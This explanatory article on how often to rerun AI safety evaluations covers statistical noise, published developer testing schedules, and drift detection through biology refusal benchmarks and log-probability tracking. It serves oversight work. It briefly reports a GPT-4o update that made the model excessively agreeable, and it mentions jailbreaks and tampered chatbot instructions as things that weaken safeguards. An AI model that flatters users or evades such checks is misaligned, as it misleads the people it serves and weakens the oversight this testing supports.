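# How often to rerun safety evaluations when model behaviour varies from run to run

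## What a safety evaluation measures and why its score varies

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do or refuses to do, where the answer bears on possible harm. Developers and government institutes run these tests before a model's release and often again afterwards, because a system in public use can change. Its developer may update the model, adjust the filters around it or move it to different servers. Its users and the material it looks up also change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that once a system is in use, whether its behaviour has changed matters more than whether one answer is good.

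Scores also vary when nothing has changed. Suppose a company sends 500 harmful requests to its chatbot every month, and the chatbot refuses 80% of them in April and 76% in May. The company has to decide whether the chatbot has become easier to misuse. If it decides wrongly, it will either have engineers look for a fault that does not exist or leave a weakened system in public use.

How often to run the test depends partly on how well evaluators can use the scores to tell these cases apart, and views on how to handle this differ considerably. One is to test on a schedule and after major changes to the model, and another is to test the live system continuously. A third is that extra test dates add little until the evaluator has repeated each test enough to know how noisy its scores are.

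### Kinds of test and kinds of repetition

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, separates what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A model may be able to write malicious code but rarely do so unless asked. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the deployed system, including its filters, refuses or blocks harmful requests. The company's monthly refusal test is a safeguard evaluation.

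The two kinds of result can go out of date for different reasons. A model's abilities change mainly when someone trains it further or gives it better tools. Safeguards can weaken even when the system hasn't changed, because people find new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a harmful request past the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment for this reason. The company would not find such a weakness by running a fixed list of 500 old requests, however often it did so.

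Replicating a test means running it several times on the same system within one evaluation to measure noise. Rerunning it means repeating the evaluation later to find out whether the system has changed. The company has rerun its test but never replicated it, so it has two scores but has not measured how much scores usually differ when the system is unchanged.

Periodic testing reruns an evaluation on a schedule. Event-triggered testing reruns it after a trigger, such as a new model or a set amount of added training. In continuous testing, the evaluator scores a steady stream of responses and acts when the running result crosses a limit. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety argument that relies on this kind of running signal, which could come from continuous evaluation or from paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. All three kinds of testing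 aim to detect drift, which is a real change, announced or not, in a deployed system's behaviour over time.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. This draw is one of several reasons why scores vary.

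| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampled responses | The chatbot refuses a request nine times in ten, and the test happens to catch the tenth. |
| Decoding seed | Two evaluators start the random-number generator from different numbers and get different draws from the same model. |
| Prompt wording | The chatbot refuses "How do I pick a lock?" and answers "Explain how lock-picking works." |
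| Training seed | A developer repeats the same safety training from a different random start, and the new model refuses slightly different requests. |
| Server conditions | On a busy afternoon the server handles requests in larger groups than at night, which alters the rounding in its calculations. |
| Automated grader | The model that labels the responses counts a half-answer with a warning as a refusal in one run and as compliance in the next. |

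Fixing the decoding seed makes the random draws reproducible but no more representative of the model's behaviour. It also does not remove variation caused by differences in arithmetic and serving (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Some items in the table can be either noise or drift. Server load that rises and falls during the week is noise, but a permanent move to different serving software is drift, because it also changes the behaviour users see. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) the same and changed only the software that ran it, and the model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts changed by 8.9 percentage points. The effect of a training seed can also be either noise or drift. If a company retrains its model and an unlucky seed makes the new one refuse less, the change is real for users, but it is weak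 evidence against the training method.

The choice of grading model is an easily overlooked source of variance in safety scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that it accounted for the largest share of the variance in a sample from a safety benchmark.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical output

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, the same prompt often produces different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

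The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The result for one request therefore depends on how busy the server is, which an outside evaluator can't see or control. The difference is usually harmless. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens nearly tie, a change in the last digit can swap their order, and everything after that token may come out differently.

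Refusals vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) found that the labels for responses to some harmful prompts switched between refusal, partial answer and compliance even at temperature zero, though some of the switching came from the grader.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 responses then matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the average slowdown of a later version at about 34%. The fix helps developers who control the servers but does little for outsiders who test through a public interface.

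Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures. If the chatbot refuses a request 60% of the time at its normal setting, a zero-temperature test may well record a refusal every time. This removes the noise but hides the fact that four in ten users would get an answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, partly because doing so can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

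### How far chance can move a score

The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score is likely to stray by chance. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, with one response to each, it is

SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With an 80% refusal rate and 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so April's score is compatible with a true rate from 76.5% to 83.5%.

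May's score also has a standard error. If the company draws fresh prompts each month, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives roughly 5 points, and two independent runs on an unchanged system would differ by less than that about 95% of the time. The four-point fall is within this range. Chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more, in either direction, in about one comparison in nine.

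Fifty requests, each reworded ten times, make 500 prompts but carry much less information than 500 separate requests, because the rewordings of a request are not independent. Miller shows how to correct for this grouping, and on one reading test the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

If the system stays the same and the company investigates every gap of more than 5 points, about 5% of comparisons will still signal a change. These are false alarms, and the chance of at least one grows with every further comparison. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a stated size. With 500 fresh prompts a month, the 5-point rule would catch a true fall from 80% to 76% only about one time in three. Raising the power to 80% at the same false-alarm rate would take about 1,700 prompts in each test. May's result is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot got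 worse, and only slightly better evidence that it did not.

### Which extra testing reduces which noise

The simple formula lumps different kinds of noise together and leaves one out. Suppose the evaluator uses *n* prompts, runs the whole test *R* times on separate occasions, and collects *K* responses to each prompt in every run. The variance of the average score is then

Var(score) = *P* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *K* × *R*) + *B* / *R*

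*P* is the variance between prompts. The chatbot nearly always refuses some prompts and often answers others, so a different set of prompts would have given a different score. Only adding more prompts shrinks this term.

*W* is within-run noise, which comes from sampling individual responses. Any additional response reduces it, whether from a new prompt, a repeated prompt or another run. *B* is between-run noise, the variation shared by all responses in one run, such as the effect of server conditions that day. Only averaging over more runs reduces *B*, no matter how many responses each run collects.

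Miller analyses the first two terms and shows that the benefit of repeated responses shrinks quickly. If refusal rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, a second response to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and four responses cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, because the prompt term remains. The between-run term is harder to measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that its estimate of sampling noise may include the effects of server load and unannounced version changes. Separating these effects from sampling noise requires runs at different times.

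Messing extends the same reasoning with a term for prompt wordings and a term for graders, each of which shrinks as more wordings or graders are used. An evaluator who uses only one wording and one grader reduces neither term, so adding prompts narrows the reported error bar without making the score correspondingly more accurate.

Whether *P* belongs in the sum depends on what the score is used for. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A claim about harmful requests in general has to include *P*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that rerunning the same questions never reveals this part of the noise. Reusing the prompts does help detect drift, however. An unchanged system has the same chance of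 refusing each prompt in both months, so *P* cancels out when the company subtracts one score from the other.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say the chatbot always refuses 350 of the 500 prompts, never refuses 50, and refuses the other 100 half the time. The average is still 80%. If the company uses the same prompts in both months and there is no between-run noise, the 95% margin for the difference falls from 5 points to 2.8, and the four-point drop looks real. Now add between-run noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

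| Testing each month | Responses collected | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one response per prompt | 500 | 5.0 points |
| One run, ten responses per prompt | 5,000 | 4.2 points |
| Four separate runs, one response per prompt | 2,000 | 2.5 points |

The conclusion about May depends on the size of *B*, which a company cannot know if it runs its test only once a month.

### Noise and bias

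Repeating an evaluation averages out noise, which scatters scores around some value, but it can't remove bias, which shifts that value. In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a model scored 0.08% on a school mathematics test when the software cut off its answers after eight tokens, and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. Repeating the eight-token test would have produced nearly the same wrong score every time, with a very small standard error. Verma also scored one saved set of responses with three different rules for extracting the final answer, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

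Close agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. Agreement across five runs was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but comparing runs detects only run-to-run variation, so it misses errors from the choice of prompt or model.

Capability tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, are broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors can raise or lower a score. OpenAI uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities.

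How much a bias matters depends on the comparison. If the company's grader is equally lenient in April and May, most of the error cancels when someone subtracts one month's score from the other, but not when someone compares a score with a fixed limit. One such limit is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The error also cancels only while the bias stays constant. If the supplier updates the grader between the two months, the refusal rate can fall four points with no change in the chatbot, and extra replicates in May would only make the fall look more convincing. If the company saved the April responses, it can check for this cheaply by grading them again with the May grader.

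## The case for testing on a schedule and after major model changes

The company with the chatbot could not tell whether the fall from 80% to 76% was real. It would have helped to know whether anyone had changed the system between April and May. Scheduled and event-triggered testing relies on knowing when the system has changed. An evaluator runs a thorough test after any change that could matter, sets a deadline for the next test in case no such change occurs, and does not test at other times. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) have all published rules of roughly this kind.

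### The argument from fixed weights

A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. If nothing else in the system changes either, a test in May measures the same quantity as a test in April. The extra scores make the estimate more precise, but the developer could have gotten most of that precision in April by repeating the test over a few days.

Each extra test date also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate and the comparisons are independent, a company that tests an unchanged system twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The chance rises to 46% with monthly tests and 93% with weekly tests, unless the company adjusts its alarm threshold for the number of tests.

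An alarm is also more likely to be true when there is a reason to expect a change. Suppose a test detects a real change 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If half of all major updates shift the refusal rate, about 94% of the alarms that follow an update are true. If the rate shifts in only one ordinary month out of 50, about 25% of the alarms in ordinary months are true, and engineers investigate the rest for faults that do not exist. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever changes are rarer between updates than after them. How rare they are in released systems has to be measured.

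Thorough tests can also be too slow to repeat for every release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests whose scores serve as a proxy for a dangerous ability, from "deep dives", which can include attacks by human experts and laboratory studies in biology. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal safety group may decide that no further work is necessary or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI made this split because it had begun to release better models more often, and expert studies could not keep up. It still wanted periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests measured the right thing.

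Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its 2023 rules for handling catastrophic risks, set a shorter interval of three months, which the company doubled in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed about a month for a full assessment. At that pace, a team testing every three months would spend a third of its time on assessments. Anthropic's policy page (2026) records that the company finished one round three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

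This is fairly direct evidence that frequent testing can make tests worse. However, it comes from Anthropic's explanation of why it relaxed its own rule, and the company gave no measurements of how much the quality improved. It also doesn't count against frequent tests that take hardly any of an expert's time, such as a script that sends 500 requests to a chatbot.

### Why fixed weights still need a deadline

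A model that nobody has updated still needs retesting, because people can get more capability out of the same weights as their methods improve. This work, which evaluators call elicitation, includes better prompts, extra tools, light further training and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps.

One simple technique, best-of-N, lets the model make several attempts and keeps the best. A model might succeed at a hacking task on 10% of attempts. If a user can run it ten times and tell when an attempt has worked, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A test that allowed only one attempt would greatly understate the danger from a user who keeps trying.

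OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time as a rough measure of these gains because it had no better metric.

A scheduled retest that reuses the old prompts and tools would miss the gains from better elicitation that justify the schedule, so evaluators have to use the best current methods. It helps to run the old set-up alongside the new one. If the model's weights are fixed, any change in the old set-up's score is a guide to the noise, and the gap between the two set-ups shows what the newer elicitation methods have added.

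A longer interval between tests also calls for a wider safety margin, because a model that scores just below a capability threshold today may pass it before the next test. Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold "buffer" in scale between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support it, and asked for informal forecasts instead.

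Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) handles the same problem with "alert thresholds", which Google sets to flag a model that might reach a critical level of ability before its next assessment. If the rate of progress makes the margin look too thin, Google may test more often or move the alert. A fixed six-month interval lacks this flexibility because the test comes due at the same time even if fast progress may have added several times as much ability as slow progress would have.

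### What the published rules require

From October 2024 until a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of progress explained below, or six months of accumulated improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the staff member responsible for the policy could order it.

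Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, contains neither trigger. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

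How often Anthropic reports does not determine how often it tests. Each Risk Report has to document the evaluations of every model it covers, but the policy does not require new ones. If Anthropic tested a model in January, it could present those results in a March report and again in August. It could also test a model every week and report twice a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers several models and includes notes on unreleased ones, so a single report may combine results of quite different ages.

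The 30-day period for internal models also has a gap, because it starts when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. This makes the clause more important, because a trigger tied to public release has no effect during a pause. Reports due on a fixed schedule would still be required.

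Regulators have also added rules that follow a schedule. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to report on their models' risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the Code, commits it to updating a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

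Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mandates quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. They consider the content of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect. The comparison below ends with the rules in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Rules | Event-based rule | Calendar rule |
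|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Published analysis of a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Automated tests before releasing a frontier model, after a major change in how people can use an existing one, or after an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Periodic deep dives, with no interval given |
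| OpenAI, under the EU Code | Updated report when the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds | Decision every six months on whether to update |
| Google, version 3.1 | Assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again if a later version's gains could undermine the case for accepting its risks | No fixed interval |
| Meta | Report on a new model, an update with substantially more computing, or a change that materially raises dangerous abilities | Regular assessment of internal use, with no interval given |
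| SB 53 | Transparency report on each covered model | Quarterly report on catastrophic risk |

Only the first row sets a deadline for developers to retest a model. OpenAI's six-monthly decision comes close, but it has an exception for unchanged capabilities, which requires OpenAI to know that they haven't changed. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable moments to find out. If such a test is small, it will often miss a real change, so finding no change is a weak reason to skip the update.

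A trigger based on the size of a change must also specify which earlier version to compare the new one with. Suppose each of four successive updates raises effective compute by half. No update comes near a fourfold rise on its own, but together they amount to a fivefold rise (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Anthropic's old rule would have required a new assessment, because it measured from the last fully assessed model. Google also compares a new version with the last fully assessed one. Meta compares the compute used for an update with the total used for the last version that had a report, but presumes that a modified model keeps its old risk rating if the modification is not "material". Several small additions of tools or training could avoid reassessment if Meta judged each one separately.

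Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's two frameworks and Google's rules on when to assess a model don't mention statistical noise. OpenAI does allow its safety group to consider how robust the methods behind a result are, which could include noise. But none of these documents gives a statistical definition of words such as "material" and "significantly", so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same four-point rise in a hacking score is a material gain or due to chance.

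Meta repeats attempts in its cybersecurity tests to avoid underestimating a persistent attacker, not to measure how uncertain the result is. It gives a model ten independent attempts at each simple hacking challenge and estimates the chance that at least one succeeds. If the result is below 75% in every category, the model stays in the lowest risk band. A model that solves a challenge in only 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The ten attempts yield only one pass or fail per challenge, so a category of 20 such challenges would have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

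### Whether effective compute still tracks ability

Anthropic's fourfold trigger needed a way to compare models that differ in both size and training method. Effective compute does this by working backwards from performance. Developers have found that test performance tends to rise in a regular way with the amount of computing they use in training. If *f* is the trend that links computing to performance, and *C* is the computing behind the older model, then the rise in effective compute is the number *K* for which

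performance of the new model = *f* ( *K* × *C* )

Suppose each doubling of training compute has added 10 points to a test score. A new model that scores 20 points higher than its predecessor then has four times the effective compute. The developer may have used four times as much compute, or twice as much with a training method that was twice as efficient.

*K* is calculated from a test score, so noise in the score makes *K* uncertain too. If the 20-point difference has a 95% margin of error of 5 points, as in the company's comparison of two months, the true rise could be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold. Whether a developer near the limit owes a full assessment could then depend on chance. A wide margin below the capability threshold limits the damage from a late trigger, but whoever sets that margin has to allow for late triggers.

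A more serious difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. A count of the raw computing used in training would understate such gains, but effective compute could in principle capture them because it depends on how well the model performs.

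Anthropic's version of the measure was less suited to tracking gains made after pretraining. It defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. If reinforcement learning later doubled the model's success at hacking, the measure taken in pretraining would not change. The fourfold rule would therefore not trigger a new assessment, and only the six-month clause would make one due.

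Applying the measure after reinforcement learning would help, but a single number could still be misleading. Training on programming tasks might greatly raise a model's coding scores while barely improving its knowledge of biology, and a weighted average would understate the gain in coding. Using a separate value of *K* for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but it would require more tests, with more noise in each. Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question.

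The phrase "significantly more capable" in version 3.4 covers gains from any kind of training, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Under the old rule, someone with the test scores could have calculated whether an assessment was due, whereas now it depends on Anthropic's judgement. Williams and Freund similarly criticise the new policy's transparency measures for still relying largely on self-reporting.

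### What the schedule misses when filters change

The argument from fixed weights applies to the model, but users interact with a whole system. A developer can loosen a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions or move to new serving software without changing the weights. Pape and colleagues' experiment with serving software shows that such changes can have effects large enough to matter.

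Capability evaluations can't reveal a weakened filter, or one switched off by mistake, however often a developer runs them, because testers try to remove safeguards before measuring what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing models without safety mechanisms that could hide their abilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, and Meta typically tests before it adds protections.

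Safeguards therefore need their own rules on timing, and the published ones are loose. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to re-approve its stronger safeguards at least once a year. Under version 3.4, the company should try hard to ensure that lasting changes to its protections do not significantly raise the risk, and it generally reports noteworthy changes in the next Risk Report. Each report covers the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the public might not learn of a change made the day after that date for about seven months. OpenAI and Meta tie reassessment to significant changes in how they deploy a model. This works for changes that someone recognises as significant, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, but does little to catch an accidental fault.

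In practice, Anthropic tests its safeguards without waiting for a scheduled date. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes continual attacks on them, including a program that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system was meant to find at least as much as all the program's participants combined. The schedule in Anthropic's policy governs what it reports about these safeguards much more than how often it tests them.

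Defenders of event-triggered testing can answer that any change to the system should trigger a test, including changes to filters and serving software. A refusal test with 500 prompts is small enough to run each time. But filters change often, and testing after every update would bring back the false alarms that event-triggered testing was meant to avoid. Anthropic, for example, said in plans published in October 2024 that it would regularly update its filters with newly discovered jailbreaks. A developer could reduce the false alarms by testing only after larger updates, but only if it could tell in advance which updates would have large effects.

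Testing in response to changes works only if the evaluator knows when the system has changed. A developer can log its own updates, but a company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model may not be told when the supplier adjusts a filter, so it would not know to run a test.

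## The case for testing continuously after release

A company that rents its model from a supplier can check for unannounced changes itself by continuing to test the live system. The argument for doing so is that operators change filters, instructions, servers and weights between releases. If such changes are common, unannounced and large enough to matter, a score from launch day soon stops applying to the live system.

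### How much changes without notice

Suppliers update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the name customers use to access the model, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about such changes. Eight kept public release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. None gave outsiders a way to check that the system answering their requests was the one covered by the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

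Customers can often request a dated version instead, but the set-up that serves it can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt 69,600 times to six OpenAI model names over two months. They recorded the label that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the serving set-up. Even the steadiest dated version returned 37 different labels. These counts show that the set-up kept varying, but they don't establish that behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers.

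A model's behaviour can depend heavily on how it is accessed. In an experiment in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), one model version refused in all 15 runs to rate the scientific reliability of an ethnonationalist claim. The same version never refused when the researchers used it through its API, the connection that other software uses.

Scheduled tests can miss short-lived faults. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. A monthly test would have had about a 13% chance of falling within those four days. Users noticed this fault, but someone who benefits from a weakened filter has no reason to report it.

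Other faults do not appear in the operator's own records. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. It also describes server faults at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. A rule that requires a test after each approved change would not have covered a change made by an employee who bypassed approval.

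These cases show that systems change, but not how often their safety changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of drift. One tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of the reviewed studies reported the smallest change it could detect.

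### Repeated tests of biology safeguards

The best evidence on safeguards comes from BioTIER, a test of how models handle questions about biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it from 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand, and sorted the prompts into three risk tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Example of a topic | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading the screening of DNA orders | Refuse |
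| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | General methods of virus engineering | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | How vaccines work | Answer |

The refusal score covers the first two tiers, and the benign-answer score covers the third. A system that blocked every question about biology would get 100% for refusals and 0% for benign answers, so reading the two scores together shows whether refusals rose because the system got better at picking out harmful questions or because it became more cautious about all of them.

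In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models each prompt ten times. On 2 July they reran the test on four of the models with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) adds results from regular runs in October and November.

| Model and score | Earlier run | Later run | Change in points | Largest 95% margin from sampling |
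|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusal | 45.5% (11 May) | 73.5% (2 July) | +28.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, refusal | 67.2% (11 May) | 52.3% (2 July) | −14.9 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.20, refusal | 80.2% (12 May) | 68.0% (2 July) | −12.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, refusal | 94.9% (28 May) | 95.0% (2 July) | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, benign answers | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) | +19.4 | 11.3 |
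| Grok 4.7, refusal | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) | about −8.5 | 5.0 |

The paper plots 95% confidence intervals without printing their widths. The last column therefore gives an upper limit on within-run noise in the gap between two runs, calculated from the size of the runs with the usual standard-error formula. The true margins are smaller because both runs used the same prompts. SecureBio's November post gives neither error bars nor the number of repeats, so the last two rows assume the worst case of one response per prompt. Even so, every shift except Claude Opus 4.8's is larger than sampling can explain.

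Between-run noise is harder to exclude. Grok 4.20's fall would be unremarkable if that noise had a standard deviation of more than 4 points. There is little sign of noise that large. The benign-answer scores of all four models moved by no more than about 2 points between May and July, and most of the models that SecureBio followed in the autumn were steady. However, scores close to 100% have little room to move, so they are a weak guide to how much a score of 70% would vary. Several runs within one week would have measured the noise directly.

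The kind of refusal is stronger evidence of a change in the system than the frequency of refusals. A model can refuse in a written reply, or a filter can block the exchange, in which case the API returns a code instead of an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were all written replies in May and almost all blocks in July. Chance does not turn written refusals into blocks, and extra safety training would have produced more written refusals, so SecureBio inferred that Google had added a filter or made one stricter. A change in the grading models cannot explain the result either, because the test counts a block as a refusal without using them. SecureBio also traced the shifts in Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks.

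Filters seem to cause many of the refusals in biology generally. In BioSecBench-Refusal (Wintermute et al., 2026), filters that acted before the model began to reason were the most common cause of refusals. In RefusalBench (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026), 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code.

When a response is blocked, an outsider can't tell which safeguard blocked it. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that developers may filter outputs or read signals from inside the model, and an outsider sees the same code in each case. The block also hides what the model would have written, so an outsider can't rule out that Gemini's weights changed too.

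Anthropic disclosed its change indirectly. On 9 November, the company wrote in the documentation for its next models that it had continued to reduce false positives in its safety filters. By then SecureBio had measured the effect on Opus 5.5. A customer who waited for Anthropic's notice would have learned of the change at least four days late.

It is less clear how fast such changes happen. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which announced the test, describes scores as changing "from one day to the next". The runs behind that statement were five to seven weeks apart, so they do not show whether the scores changed suddenly or gradually. The Opus 5.5 result places one change within a single week. Weekly tests are enough to find shifts of this size, and the BioTIER results do not show that hourly tests would find more.

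### How one token can reveal a change

A BioTIER run with ten repeats takes 5,420 responses, most of which need grading. That is a lot to do every hour for hundreds of systems. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for a cheaper sign that a system had changed at all. Their method uses the probabilities that a model computes before the software picks a token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these, and the tester proceeds as follows:

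1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates (between 5 and 20, depending on the API).
2. Repeat the request many times, because server conditions make the values wobble.
3. For each candidate token, average the values from an earlier period and from a later one.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two periods across all *n* candidate tokens:

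*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ | earlier average − later average |

5. Shuffle the readings from both periods together, split them at random and recalculate *S*. If very few of many such splits give an *S* as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

An unrelated letter works because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually changes all its weights a little, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. The probabilities also carry far more information than the chosen tokens. Suppose an update lowers the chance of one token from 60% to 55%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 1,500 responses before the update and 1,500 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. A tester who sees log probabilities can read the change directly, with only rounding noise as error.

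Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open-weight models. One repeats 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares the text of 50-token responses to 25 prompts. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

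| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing response text | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

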